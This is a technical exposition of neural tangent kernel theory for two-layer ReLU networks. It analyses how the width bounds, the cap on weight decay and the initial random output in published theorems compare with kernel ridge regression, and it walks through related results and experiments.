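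If H(t) is within Λ0/2 of H, its smallest eigenvalue is at least Λ0/2. The first term then reduces the squared distance ‖u − u*‖² at a relative rate of at least Λ0 + λ. The proof gives up half of this rate to absorb the second term, which is possible as long as the distance is above ε and

‖H(t) − H‖ ≤ ε(Λ0 + λ)/(4‖Y − u*‖).

Under this condition, the squared distance falls at least as fast as e^(−(Λ0 + λ)t/2) until the distance reaches ε, and then the distance stays below ε until T. The guaranteed rate for kernel ridge regression itself is four times as high. If the squared distance starts at about n, the network gets within ε in time at most (2/Λ0) log(n/ε²), which is about 184 in the example. The theorem omits the factor 2 log(n/ε²) and gives the time as 1/Λ0, which is 10.

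### Training time and training steps

In both theorems, T is described as a "number of iterations", but no step size appears and the proof follows gradient flow, so T is a length of continuous time. In the conference version, Lee and colleagues restore the missing square in the objective for the Gaussian start, but the objective for leverage scores still lacks one.

Gradient descent is harder to analyse than gradient flow because a single step can carry a unit across the point where it switches, and the change in the output is then no longer the gradient times the step. For unpenalised training, Song and Yang separate the units that could flip within a radius R from those that cannot. The usual calculation is exact for the units that cannot flip, and the others are few enough that a crude bound suffices. With a radius of Λ0/(64n) and a step size η of Λ0/(4n²), each step multiplies the squared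 training error by at most 1 − ηΛ0/2.

With steps of that size, a training time of 1/Λ0 takes about n²/Λ0² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, or a million in the example. Lee and colleagues do not make the corresponding argument for convergence to u*, but the same separation of units would probably work.

### Where n^4 and 1/ε come from

Lee and colleagues list five inequalities that the induction requires and state that their choice of width satisfies them all, but they don't give the width that each one requires. These widths can be found by substituting ε_W and the kernel error from above. The last two inequalities also require an estimate of ‖Y − u*‖. Since Y − u* = λ(H + λI)^(-1)Y, this distance is at most about λ√n/Λ0, which is √n/(√m Λ0) when λ is at its cap.

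The results below are for κ = 1 and d no larger than n², again without constants and logarithms.

| Inequality | Width required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε_W ≤ 1 | n²/Λ0² | 10^6 |
| 2nε_W ≤ Λ0/4 | n^4/Λ0^4 | 10^12 |
| ‖H(0) − H‖ ≤ Λ0/4 | n²/Λ0² | 10^6 |
| ‖H(0) − H‖ ≤ ε(Λ0 + λ)/(8‖Y − u*‖) | n^1.5/(Λ0² ε) | 10^6 |
| 2nε_W ≤ ε(Λ0 + λ)/(8‖Y − u*‖) | n^2.5/(Λ0³ ε) | 10^9 |

The power n^4 arises because the kernel must not drift by more than Λ0/4 during training. The movement n/(√m Λ0), multiplied by 2n for the flips, has to stay below Λ0/4, so √m must be at least of order n²/Λ0², and m at least of order n^4/Λ0^4. The distance the weights travel contributes one factor of n², and the effect of flips on an n by n matrix contributes the other. With the factor of 4 in the proof's distance bound, the inequality requires about 1,024 n^4/Λ0^4 units, or 10^15 in the example, which is already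 more than the headline figure of 10^14.

The factor 1/ε comes from the last inequality, which limits how far changes in the kernel can move the predictions from u*. In that inequality, the kernel error, which is of order 1/√m, multiplies ‖Y − u*‖, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m under the cap on λ. The product is of order 1/m, so a width proportional to 1/ε is enough. An error of order 1/√m would usually require a width proportional to 1/ε².

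The two requirements apply separately, so the width only has to exceed the larger of them. The published formula instead multiplies the highest power from each, along with a factor of d. In the example, the largest entry in the table is 10^12, a hundredth of what the formula gives. The tolerance ε affects the required width only when it is below about Λ0/n^1.5, which is 10^(-4) in the example. For any larger tolerance, a network wide enough to keep its kernel stable is also wide enough to reach the required accuracy.

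### From the training inputs to a test input

At a test input, the proof compares the network with the kernel predictor, both at training time T, and then compares the kernel predictor at T with its limit, the ridge prediction. The parameters of the kernel model approach their final values at rate κ²Λ0 + λ, so taking T of order 1/(κ²Λ0), times a logarithmic factor, brings the kernel prediction within ε/2 of the ridge prediction.

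For the first comparison, let k be the list of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and let k_t be the corresponding list for the network at time t. Write v for the kernel method's training predictions and u for the network's. The difference D between the two test predictions then satisfies

dD/dt = κ²(k_t − k)ᵀ(Y − v) + κ²k_tᵀ(v − u) − λD.

The last term only shrinks the difference. The others, together with the value of D at time zero, leave three sources of error:

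- The network's initial output, which is κ times a random function. Let ε_init be a bound on this output at every training and test input.
- The test kernel. If k_t differs from k by at most ε_K, the network responds to the training errors with slightly wrong weights. Summed over training, the effect is at most about √n ε_K/Λ0.
- The training path. The network's predictions on the training inputs differ from those of the kernel method along the way, and the test prediction inherits the difference. If ‖H(t) − H‖ is at most ε_H, the effect is at most about nε_init/Λ0 + nε_H/Λ0².

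The multiplier κ does not appear in these bounds because a small κ slows training down by exactly as much as it lengthens T, so κ²T is always about 1/Λ0. For the total to be of order ε, it is enough to have

ε_init ≤ εΛ0/n, ε_K ≤ εΛ0/√n and ε_H ≤ εΛ0²/n.

The condition on ε_init determines κ. Before training, the unscaled network's output is at most 2 log(2m/δ) in absolute value with high probability at any width, and adding hidden units does not shrink it. The output is therefore multiplied by κ ≈ εΛ0/n, which is 10^(-4) in the example.

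The initial output has to be smaller than the tolerance by a factor of n/Λ0 because it affects the test prediction indirectly, by changing the course of training. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the initial outputs at the n training inputs, each of size ε_init, all push the test prediction in the same direction for a time 1/Λ0.

The guarantee is for one test input that does not depend on the initial weights. A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, extends it to N test inputs if we replace δ by δ/N, and the width grows only by powers of log N. Arora and colleagues note that their theorem for training without a penalty extends to exponentially many test inputs in the same way. The extended guarantee is enough to compare the network and the kernel method on a held-out test set of any realistic size, but it does not cover all possible inputs at once.

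### Where n^10 and ε^(-6) come from

The condition on ε_H is the most demanding. Since flips can change the kernel by 2nε_W, no weight vector may move further than about

ε_W ≤ εΛ0²/(2n²).

In the example, this limit is 5 × 10^(-8). The training theorem allows a movement of Λ0/(8n), which is about 2,500 times as much. Meanwhile, the small multiplier makes training longer by a factor of 1/κ², or 10^8, and the proof's bound on the movement grows by the same factor:

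ε_W ≈ (n + √d)/(√m κ²Λ0).

Combining the two and leaving d aside gives

m ≥ n^6/(κ^4 ε² Λ0^6).

Substituting κ = εΛ0/n into this formula adds a factor of n^4/(ε^4 Λ0^4) and gives n^10/(ε^6 Λ0^10), which is the published bound without its factor d. In the example, the small multiplier κ accounts for a factor of 10^16. If the network's initial output were zero, this multiplier would be unnecessary, and the same calculation with κ = 1 would give 10^20 units, or 10^21 with the factor d.

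The remaining powers come from the accuracy requirement. The dependence on 1/ε² is the usual one here, unlike in the training theorem, because the kernel error no longer multiplies the small distance ‖Y − u*‖. Early in training, the errors on the training inputs are of order one per input, and any kernel error then changes the path the network takes to its final predictions. Later training corrects these deviations on the training inputs, but they persist at a test input because there is no label to correct them.

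### Slack in the two formulas

Parts of these widths come from simplifications in the proof, and one can remove them without any new lemma.

The loss term in the equation for the weights contains a factor of κ, because the gradient of κf is κ times the gradient of f. Lee and colleagues include this factor when they first derive the equation but omit it from the version they bound. The theorem still holds, because κ is below one and the omission only makes the bound larger than necessary. With the factor restored, the loss moves each weight vector by n/(√m κΛ0), which requires a width of only n^8/(ε^4 Λ0^8). The weight decay term does not contain κ and still requires a width of n^8 d/(ε^6 Λ0^10). In the example, the larger of the two widths is 10^33, compared with the published 10^37.

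The decay part is itself avoidable. The proof treats weight decay like any other movement that might flip a unit, but shrinking on its own flips none. Let g_r(s) be the loss part of the velocity at time s. The solution of the weight equation is

w_r(t) = e^(−λt) [w_r(0) + ∫ e^(λs) g_r(s) ds],

with the integral running from 0 to t. The factor in front is positive, so whether the unit is on depends only on the bracket. Inside it, the initial vector changes only through the loss, by at most e^(λT) times the movement from the loss alone. Under the theorems' conditions λT is close to zero and this factor is close to one. The term with √d then drops out of the flip count, and d disappears from both widths.

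After these changes, the required width is the larger of n^4/Λ0^4 and n^2.5/(Λ0³ε) for the training inputs, and n^8/(ε^4 Λ0^8) for a test input. In the example, these widths are 10^12 and 10^28 units. Song and Yang also require n^4/Λ0^4 for the training inputs without a penalty, so for moderate tolerances a penalty below the cap requires no extra width.

Song and Yang also obtain a bound without d for a penalised network, but their penalty is anchored and scaled as β/m, where β is a coefficient. The gradient of this penalty starts at zero and stays small, so no term with √d arises. Their width is again of order n^4/Λ0^4. However, their theorem compares the predictions with the labels, not with the ridge solution. It shows that the squared training error falls exponentially to a small remainder for a fixed number of steps, provided that β is below a limit that depends on that number.

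## How large the penalty can be

Both theorems of Lee and colleagues for Gaussian initial weights require a very large width m and a penalty λ of at most about 1/√m. The penalty is then so weak that the ridge regression predictions nearly equal the labels. A network trained without a penalty would match those predictions equally well at any tolerance of practical interest.

The cap on λ comes from the method of proof. Weight decay shrinks a unit's weights without switching the unit on or off. With a proof that uses this fact, λ can stay fixed as the width grows, or even increase with the number of examples.

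### The ridge that the theorems permit

Lee and colleagues bound the distance between the ridge predictions u* and the labels Y because it multiplies the kernel error in their proof. With the parameters of the test theorem, the bound is about n^(-2.5), or 10^(-5) for 100 inputs. They do not compare this distance with the tolerance ε, but the comparison takes only a few lines.

For the training theorem, the distance is at most λ√n/Λ0. Setting λ to 1/√m and m to the smallest permitted width, n^4 d/(Λ0^4 ε), gives

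‖Y − u*‖ ≤ Λ0 √ε/(n^1.5 √d).

The right-hand side is below ε whenever ε exceeds Λ0²/(n³d). For n = 100, d = 10 and Λ0 = 0.1, this threshold is 10^(-9), which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. A wider network doesn't help, because extra width lowers the cap on λ and moves u* even closer to Y.

In the test theorem, the multiplier κ reduces the kernel by a factor of κ², so the ridge acts on H with an effective strength of λ/κ². This is larger than λ, but under the theorem's conditions it is still at most εΛ0³/(n³√d). Kernel values never exceed 1/2, so removing the ridge changes the prediction at a test input by at most (λ/κ²) n/(2Λ0²), and therefore by at most

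εΛ0/(2n²√d).

This is below ε for every ε. The table gives the numbers for the same example with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Training inputs | One test input |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest permitted width | 10^14 | 10^37 |
| Largest permitted λ | 10^(-7) | 3 × 10^(-19) |
| Effective ridge, λ/κ² | 10^(-7) | 3 × 10^(-11) |
| Largest gap between ridge and no-ridge predictions | 10^(-5) | 2 × 10^(-7) |
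| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The logarithms are unlikely to change the conclusion. With δ = 0.01, log(n/(εδΛ0)) is about 14, and even its cube is smaller than the factor of 10,000 between the gap and the tolerance in the training column.

The training theorem therefore places the network within 0.1 of a point that is within 0.00001 of the labels. Song and Yang had already shown that an unpenalised network of similar width reaches the labels. The new theorem adds that the network still gets close to them under very weak weight decay, but it gives no evidence that the network shrinks each component of the labels by the same amount as ridge regression.

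The problem is milder but still present with two inputs at 60 degrees. The formula for the training inputs gives a width of about 26,000, which limits λ to at most 0.006. At that limit, ridge regression keeps 98 per cent of the label vector (1, −1), and the loss is too small to detect at a tolerance of 0.1. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 keeps 77 per cent, but the limit allows that value only in networks with at most 100 hidden units.

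The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the small λ in Lee and colleagues' paper also doubted that the theorems could lead to reasonable rates of convergence. Approximating the kernel with finitely many units is meant to reduce the computation that kernel ridge regression needs, and the reviewer thought such a large m might defeat that purpose. Lee and colleagues replied that their widths are polynomial in n and 1/Λ0 and match the best known results when λ is zero. This only partly answers the complaint about width, since a polynomial can still be very large. They conceded the point about λ, but believed that a more advanced analysis could relax the constraint and left it to future work.

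### Why the proof needs the cap

The proof counts the distance that weight decay moves each weight vector, about λ√d/Λ0, as movement that could switch the unit on or off. To keep the kernel stable, it allows a total movement of only Λ0/(8n). Hence

λ ≤ Λ0²/(8n√d).

This limit does not depend on the width. Adding hidden units reduces the movement caused by the loss, but every weight vector still has length about √d and still shrinks at rate λ. In the example with 100 inputs, the limit is 4 × 10^(-6). The theorems' cap of 1/√m is stricter, and it conveniently makes the movements caused by the loss and the penalty shrink together as the network gets wider.

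Even at the higher limit, the ridge would remove at most Λ0/(8n√d), or 0.004 per cent, of any component of the labels. So a proof that counts movement this way cannot cover a noticeable ridge at any width. With two inputs and λ = 0.1, decay alone would account for a movement of 0.42, about 20 times what the proof allows.

### Shrinking a weight does not switch its unit

Since shrinking alone switches no unit, it helps to separate the shrunken initial weights from everything that the loss has added:

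w_r(t) = e^(-λt) w_r(0) + (learned part).

The activation pattern stays the same as long as, for each input, the first term's inner product with the input is larger in absolute value than the second term's. The total distance from w_r(0) therefore no longer matters.

The learned part has a simple form if the kernel stays close to H and the network's output starts near zero. Every past contribution of the loss has decayed since it was made, and the accumulated sum is

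(a_r/√m) Σ_i α_i(t) 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, the coefficient vector α(t) equals the label component times (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)t))/(μ + λ). As training continues, α(t) approaches (H + λI)^(-1)Y, the coefficients of kernel ridge regression. Its length is at most √n/(Λ0 + λ), so the absolute values of its n entries add up to at most n/(Λ0 + λ), and the learned part of any weight vector has length at most

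n/(√m(Λ0 + λ)).

(The formula for the sum assumes that few units switch, but the bound on its length has the same order if the pattern changes along the way.)

In the two-input example with λ = 0.1, the predictions come within one per cent of their limits at t = 10.6. By then e^(-λt) is 0.35, so weight decay has removed 65 per cent of every initial weight vector. The learned part of each weight vector has length at most 2.31/√m, where 2.31 is the size of the two ridge coefficients. With 10,000 hidden units this bound is 0.023, so a unit can have switched for an input only if the product of its initial weights with that input was below 0.023/0.35, or 0.067, in absolute value. About 5 per cent of the units start in that range. With a million units, about 0.5 per cent do.

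### How long the patterns last

The initial part shrinks exponentially while the learned part approaches a fixed size, so the patterns cannot survive forever. At time t, a unit can have switched for x_i only if its initial product with x_i was below e^(λt) n/(√m(Λ0 + λ)). This range reaches the size of a typical product, which is about one, at

t_end ≈ (1/λ) log(√m(Λ0 + λ)/n).

After t_end, the learned part largely decides which units are on, and the kernel may no longer resemble H. Kernel ridge regression gets within distance ε of its limit at about

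t_fit ≈ (1/(Λ0 + λ)) log(√n/ε).

The fit can finish before the patterns break up if t_fit is less than t_end, which requires

√m ≥ [n/(Λ0 + λ)] (√n/ε)^(λ/(Λ0 + λ)).

The exponent is always below one, so the width stays polynomial in n and 1/ε for every fixed λ. With the exact length 2.31/√m, t_end in the two-input example is about 38 for 10,000 hidden units and 61 for a million, both well beyond t = 10.6. The window grows slowly with width. Multiplying the width by 100 extends it by log(10)/λ, or 23 units of time here.

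Matching the ridge predictions accurately requires more than this minimum. An error in the kernel now changes the limit of training, and Y − u* is no longer tiny. Combining the flip bound with Lee and colleagues' condition on the kernel error gives, without constants,

m ≈ λ² n^5 (n/ε²)^(λ/(Λ0 + λ))/(ε²(Λ0 + λ)^6).

For the 100 inputs with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this width is about 10^16 hidden units, roughly a hundred times the width in the training theorem. But the ridge is a million times stronger and removes half of any label component along the smallest eigenvector. The estimate assumes that the network converges as fast as kernel ridge regression. At the slower rate that Lee and colleagues guarantee, the exponent λ/(Λ0 + λ) would be four times as large. The width would then be about 10^22, but still polynomial in n and 1/ε.

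### Why noisy labels need a real ridge

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Matters*, prove an equivalence for weight decay in which λ grows with the number of examples. (This is not the Hu who, with Li and Yu, proposed the anchored penalty for noisy labels.) They assume the labels are y_i = f*(x_i) + noise, where f* is an unknown function in the function space of the tangent kernel and the noise is independent across examples, with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. The network is the same two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs, except that the initial weights have standard deviation τ instead of 1.

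They measure the average squared distance between the trained network and f* over the whole sphere, and ask how fast it falls as n grows. Without a penalty, it may not fall at all. Suppose that the network is wide, the step size is small and τ is at most of order Λ0/n. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error then stays above a positive constant, however large n is, if training stops too early or continues too long. In units of training time, too early means before about 1/n and too long means after about (log n)/Λ0. (The range of permitted times printed after the theorem has its two ends reversed.)

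A network that stops training too early has learned almost nothing, while one that trains for too long has fitted the noise along with f*. The noise has about the same expected size along every eigenvector of H, whereas f* lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Fitting the labels exactly therefore means fitting many directions that contain little but noise, and the effect on predictions between the training inputs does not vanish as the training set grows.

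Lee and colleagues also train for time 1/Λ0, up to logarithmic factors, and their λ is too small to prevent the network from fitting the labels. Their training theorem therefore describes a network that reproduces noisy labels almost exactly.

One remedy is to stop training at the right time. For gradient descent on the kernel model, Hu and colleagues give a stopping time that achieves the best possible rate, but it depends on σ and on all the eigenvalues of H. They have no such rule for the network, which is one reason to use weight decay.

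### A penalty that grows with the data

Hu and colleagues analyze an update rule with separate step sizes, η_1 for the loss and η_2 for the penalty. If we write λ for their penalty coefficient μ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − η_2λ and adds the usual loss step. The effective ridge is therefore (η_2/η_1)λ.

They choose λ of order n^((d−1)/(2d−1)). The exponent is 1/3 for inputs in two dimensions and 0.47 in ten, approaching 1/2 as d grows. The loss is a sum over examples, so the penalty per example is λ/n, which still falls as n grows. The largest eigenvalues of H grow in proportion to n and eventually become much larger than λ, so the ridge mainly removes the directions with small eigenvalues.

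These statements apply to large n. In ten dimensions, a linear function of the input corresponds to eigenvalues of about n/40. If the unspecified constant in λ is 1, then at n = 1,000,000, λ is about 700 and these eigenvalues are about 25,000, so a linear target loses 3 per cent of its size. At n = 100, λ is about 9 and the eigenvalues are about 2.5, so the same target would lose nearly 80 per cent, and a user would have to tune the constant.

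The other conditions are as follows:

- The two step sizes have the same order and are smaller than n^(−(3d−1)/(2d−1)).
- The initial standard deviation τ is bounded.
- The width is at least 1/τ² times a polynomial in n and 1/Λ0, whose powers the theorem does not state.
- After k steps, the total decay η_2λk lies between the logarithms of two polynomials. The upper one includes √m, so a wider network may train for longer.

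Training therefore requires 1/(η_2λ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This number grows slightly faster than n^(2d/(2d−1)), which is about n^1.05 in ten dimensions.

Under these conditions, the distance between the network's training predictions and the ridge predictions, with ridge Cλ for a constant C, is of order

√n (1 − η_2λ)^k.

The second factor is the share of the initial weights that remains after k steps. With enough steps, the distance goes to zero as n grows. The ridge predictions remain far from the noisy labels, so matching them is a much stronger result here than in the theorems with the cap. Hu and colleagues also show that all the weights together stay within a bounded distance of their shrunken initial values, (1 − η_2λ)^k w_r(0). The bound depends on f* but does not grow with the number of noisy examples.

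For inputs outside the training set, they prove that the network's average squared error falls as n^(−d/(2d−1)), the same rate as for kernel ridge regression with this λ. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 3.7 times as many examples. The rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a faster worst-case rate over functions f* of bounded norm in the kernel's function space. This space contains no odd functions except linear ones, because f(x) − f(−x) is linear for every network of this form. The theorem therefore does not cover a cubic target such as the six alternating labels around a circle.

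Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, reach the same rate with an anchored penalty. Their method uses one fresh example per step and averages the weights over all steps to get the final network. The hidden units use a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and training also changes the output weights and biases. For a target in the function space of the ReLU kernel, their rate becomes n^(−d/(2d−1)), where n is the number of examples. Because the penalty shrinks only w_r − w_r(0), the initial weights do not decay, and the time limit on the activation patterns described above does not apply. But according to Hu and colleagues, the proof requires a width exponential in n. Suh, Ko and Huo have since proved a counterpart for deep networks with weight decay.

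### Checking the window against the proof

Hu and colleagues also compare the shrunken initial weights with a small learned part in their proof. They bound the distance between w_r after k steps and (1 − η_2λ)^k w_r(0) by a radius R of order n/(λ√m). This agrees with the earlier estimate, which had Λ0 + λ in place of λ, because λ is much larger than Λ0 here. A unit can then switch for x_i only if its initial product with x_i was below R/(1 − η_2λ)^k. With small steps, the denominator is e^(-λt) at time t = η_2k, which gives the condition derived above.

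The time limit appears in their bound on the training predictions. Before they simplify it, the distance to the ridge predictions is of order

√n e^(-λt) + n^3.5 e^(λt)/(λ²τ√m).

The first term falls as training converges. The second grows because the initial weights fade and more units can switch. Requiring the second term to be smaller than the first gives

t ≤ (1/(2λ)) log(λ²τ√m/n³).

Like t_end, this limit grows with the logarithm of the width and is inversely proportional to λ. It is shorter than t_end because the error from switched units must also stay below the remaining convergence error.

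The same expression gives the width that the theorem leaves unspecified, at least for the training inputs. At the best stopping time the two terms are equal, and their sum is of order n²/(λ√τ m^(1/4)). Bringing it down to ε takes a width of order

n^8/(λ^4 τ² ε^4).

When λ is much larger than Λ0 and τ is 1, the estimate from Lee and colleagues' lemmas becomes n^6/(λ^4 ε^4). The remaining factor of n² comes from how Hu and colleagues bound the change in the kernel. They use the older method of Du and colleagues, which gives a bound that grows as n²R, whereas the lemma that Lee and colleagues use gives one that grows as nR. With the sharper lemma, the two calculations agree in every power.

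For n = 100, λ = 9, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the older bound requires a width of about 10^16 and the newer one about 10^12. The newer width is below the 10^14 of Lee and colleagues' training theorem, even though the penalty is about 10^8 times as large. A strong penalty reduces the width needed because it speeds up convergence and keeps the learned part small. It also makes the network fit the labels less exactly, which is the purpose of the penalty when the data are noisy.

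Hu and colleagues believe the upper limit on the number of steps is unnecessary. They conjecture that the network converges to the ridge solution if training continues indefinitely, but their proof does not cover that case.

### The experiments

Hu and colleagues test whether a penalty helps with noisy labels in more realistic networks. They train networks with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units each, using an adaptive optimiser called RMSProp instead of gradient descent. They choose the penalty strength by cross-validation, which compares several values on held-out data.

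In the first experiment, the inputs are 100 random points in a two-dimensional square. The target is either zero everywhere or the squared length of the input, and the noise has a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. Over 100 repetitions at each noise level, neither the unpenalised network nor unpenalised kernel regression recovered the target well. Early stopping and a ridge penalty gave similar results for the kernel method, and the network with the l2 penalty had the lowest error for both targets. Equivalent methods should have had about equal errors, so the network's advantage suggests that a network of this size and kind differs from the kernel method.

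The second experiment uses 11,272 training images of the digits 5 and 8 from MNIST, labelled −1 and 1, and 1,866 test images. Hu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training labels, with a standard deviation from 0 to 1.5, and classified test images by the sign of the output. Every method made more mistakes as the noise increased, but the penalised network and the penalised kernel method made significantly fewer than their unpenalised versions, and their results varied less between repetitions. The early-stopped kernel method did worst when the noise was at most 0.5, possibly because its stopping rule does not account for only the sign of the output mattering, so training stops too soon.

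At a noise level of 1, the unpenalised network's error on its noisy training labels levelled off after about 10,000 iterations, while its test mistakes began to increase. The penalised network's test mistakes stayed flat beyond 50,000 iterations. Cross-validation chose λ = 200 at this noise level. This is within a factor of two of the theoretical order of λ, which is about 106 for 11,272 examples in 784 dimensions. The agreement may be partly luck, since the theorem does not specify the constant and assumes unit-length inputs and one hidden layer. The best λ also increased with the noise.

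The two experiments support using a substantial penalty on noisy data and show that its benefit extends beyond the networks in the theorem. They do not test the equivalence itself, because neither compares the network's predictions with those of kernel ridge regression input by input.

### The initial function at unseen inputs

With a substantial λ, the network's random initial output at unseen inputs also decays, at the same rate as the initial weights. Little of it is left when training stops, so Hu and colleagues' theorem does not require a small output multiplier.

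The initial weights must therefore shrink enough to make their random output negligible but remain large enough to determine the activation patterns. Both are possible in a wide network because the learned part of each weight vector is of order 1/√m. With λ = 0.1, the leftover random output falls to one per cent at t = 46. In the two-input example, the patterns have not yet broken up by then in a network with a million hidden units, but they have in one with 10,000. Under the cap in Lee and colleagues' theorems, the initial weights decay far too slowly to make the random output negligible, so it must be removed another way.

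## The network's random output before training

A network with random weights starts from a random function f_0, whereas kernel ridge regression starts from the zero function. Training removes f_0 fully at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere. To match the kernel method at a test input, one can scale f_0 down with the output multiplier κ, subtract it, or choose the initial weights so that it cancels. Lee and colleagues use scaling, which requires by far the widest network of the three methods.

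### The size of the initial output

Each hidden unit contributes ±σ(w_r·x)/√m to the output. Because the signs are random, the m contributions add up to something of order √m times 1/√m, which is one at any width. As m grows, the values of f_0 at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian with mean zero. For two unit inputs at angle θ, their covariance is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

Before training, the covariance between the network's outputs at two unit-length inputs is 0.50 when the inputs are identical, 0.30 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 0.16 when they are at a right angle. These values don't depend on width, so a wider network starts from a different random function of the same typical size.

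Deeper networks behave the same way. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) uses the Gaussian limit to bound the initial output, with high probability, by a constant independent of the width. Lee and colleagues' bound, 2 log(2m/δ), does grow slowly with m, but only because of their method of proof. With 10^14 units and δ = 0.01 it equals 75, whereas 101 Gaussian values with variance 1/2 all stay below about 3.2 with 99 per cent probability. The difference affects only the logarithmic factors in the theorems.

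### What training leaves behind

After unpenalised training, the initial function f_0 still contributes f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀH^(-1)u(0) to the network's output at an input x. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, interpret this remainder as the residual from fitting the kernel method to f_0 at the training inputs. The remainder is small where the values of f_0 at the training inputs determine f_0(x) well, and it equals f_0(x) where they give no information about it.

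For the two inputs at 60 degrees, with labels 1 and −1, how much of f_0 remains after training depends on the test input. Halfway between them, kernel regression without a ridge predicts 0, and the remainder of f_0 has a standard deviation of 0.13. At the unit vector 30 degrees beyond the first input, the prediction is 1.08 and the standard deviation is 0.32. At a vector at right angles to both inputs, the kernel values are zero, so training doesn't change the network's output and the standard deviation stays at its initial value of 0.71.

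Since f_0 has mean zero, its remainder can only increase the expected squared test error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the increase equals the kernel method's expected error in learning f_0 itself. In the example, the increase is 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 at the three points.

Averaging the predictions of independently trained networks would reduce the remainder, but going from 0.32 to 0.01 takes about 1,000 networks. Setting all the weights to zero doesn't work either, because the network then starts at a saddle point and cannot train.

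### Scaling the output down

In the running example, with 100 inputs in ten dimensions and Λ0 = ε = 0.1, the test theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a multiplier κ of about 10^(-4). Because this also multiplies the kernel by κ², the training time rises from about 10 to 10^9.

For a ReLU network with fixed output signs, this is equivalent to starting from small weights. Homogeneity gives κf(W) = f(κW), so consider the rescaled weights v_r = κw_r. Their gradient flow is

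dv_r/dt = κ² [ (a_r/√m) Σ_i (y_i − u_i) 1{v_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i − (λ/κ²) v_r ].

The expression in brackets is the ordinary flow of a network without a multiplier, with penalty strength λ/κ². The factor κ² only slows this flow down. A network with κ = 10^(-4) therefore follows the same path as an ordinary network whose initial weights are 10,000 times smaller than usual, but 100 million times more slowly. This need not require more computation, because gradient descent can take correspondingly larger steps.

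The main drawback of small initial weights is that the network must be wider. Short weight vectors change direction easily, so a given movement switches more units on or off. For initial weights of standard deviation τ, the probability that a unit can flip is proportional to 1/τ, and the width needed to keep the kernel stable is proportional to 1/τ². Setting τ = 10^(-4) therefore increases the required width by a factor of 10^8. The published proof requires the square of this factor, 10^16, because its bounds are loose.

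Scaling also never removes f_0 completely. A smaller tolerance ε requires a smaller κ, and hence a wider network.

### Subtracting the initial output

One can instead train g(x) = f(x) − f_0(x), where f_0 is computed from a frozen copy of the initial weights. At every width, g starts at exactly zero. The gradients, the kernel and the training time stay the same because f_0 does not depend on the trained weights. According to Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, the main drawback is the memory needed for the second set of weights, which can be prohibitive for large networks. Each prediction also needs a pass through the frozen copy, but training computes no gradients for it.

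Subtraction works cleanly with an anchored penalty, which then gives ridge regression from zero. Weight decay acts on f, not on g, so at the training inputs

dg/dt = H(t)(Y − g) − λ(g + f_0).

Decay removes f_0 from the network, so the subtraction removes it twice. If the untrained network in the two-input example outputs 0.5 and −0.5, and λ = 0.1, the prediction at the first input converges to 0.65, while ridge regression gives 0.77. At an input at right angles to both, g moves from zero towards −f_0. The error is negligible at the very small penalties that Lee and colleagues allow, but not at the larger penalties needed for noisy labels.

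### Starting from a chosen function

The same construction can give the network any starting function. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues train f(x) − f_0(x) + p(x), where p is a function that the user chooses. They prove that with an anchored penalty and a smooth activation function, the trained predictor approaches

p(x) + k(x)ᵀ(H + λI)^(-1)(Y − p(X))

as the width goes to infinity, where p(X) lists the values of p at the training inputs. In the Gaussian-process interpretation, p takes the place of f_0 as the prior mean, the expected value of the unknown function before any data arrive. This limit no longer depends on the random initial weights. Without the shift, each network converges to a different function, and the spread of those functions is not the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would assign.

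Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compare the predictions of trained networks and kernel ridge regression at individual inputs, using p = 0. They use a synthetic data set, with a few hundred noisy values of sin(x) + cos(2x) in several input dimensions, and three standard regression sets, Airline, Taxi and UCI Year. On all of them, as the network became wider, the largest difference between the two predictions on held-out inputs shrank, and so did the distance between the trained weights and those of the linearised model. The synthetic experiments used λ = 0.5 at every width, so they support the equivalence for a substantial ridge, but with an anchored penalty rather than weight decay. The range of widths was limited because computing and inverting the kernel matrix came to require too much computation, though training the networks still required much less.

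Another experiment tests whether a good starting function p reduces the number of training examples needed. Two artificial tasks share the component sin(x) but differ in their faster oscillations. A network trained on the first task served as p for the second. Starting from this p gave lower test error than starting from p = 0 at every sample size, most clearly with 20 examples or fewer. Because the tasks were built to share a component, the experiment shows that the method can exploit a good starting function but gives little evidence of how often one is available.

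### Pairing the hidden units

Mirrored initialization makes the network's initial output zero without subtracting a frozen copy of the network. Half of the hidden units get independent Gaussian weights and random output signs. Each remaining unit is paired with one of these and gets the same weights but the opposite output sign. The two outputs in each pair cancel for every input, so f_0 is zero everywhere.

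The pairs do not stay cancelled during training. Because their signs are opposite, the loss pushes the two weight vectors in opposite directions, from w to w + Δ and w − Δ. If both units are on for x, together they contribute

(1/√m) [(w + Δ)·x − (w − Δ)·x] = 2Δ·x/√m.

The random vector w cancels, leaving only the learned part Δ. Weight decay shrinks w equally in both units, so w still cancels. A mirrored start therefore works even when λ is large, unlike subtracting the network's initial output.

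Pairing leaves the expected kernel unchanged, since each unit still has a Gaussian weight vector and the signs square to one. But only m/2 of the vectors are independent, so H(0) deviates from H as much as it would in an unpaired network of half the width, and doubling the width compensates. Training takes the same time as from an unpaired start.

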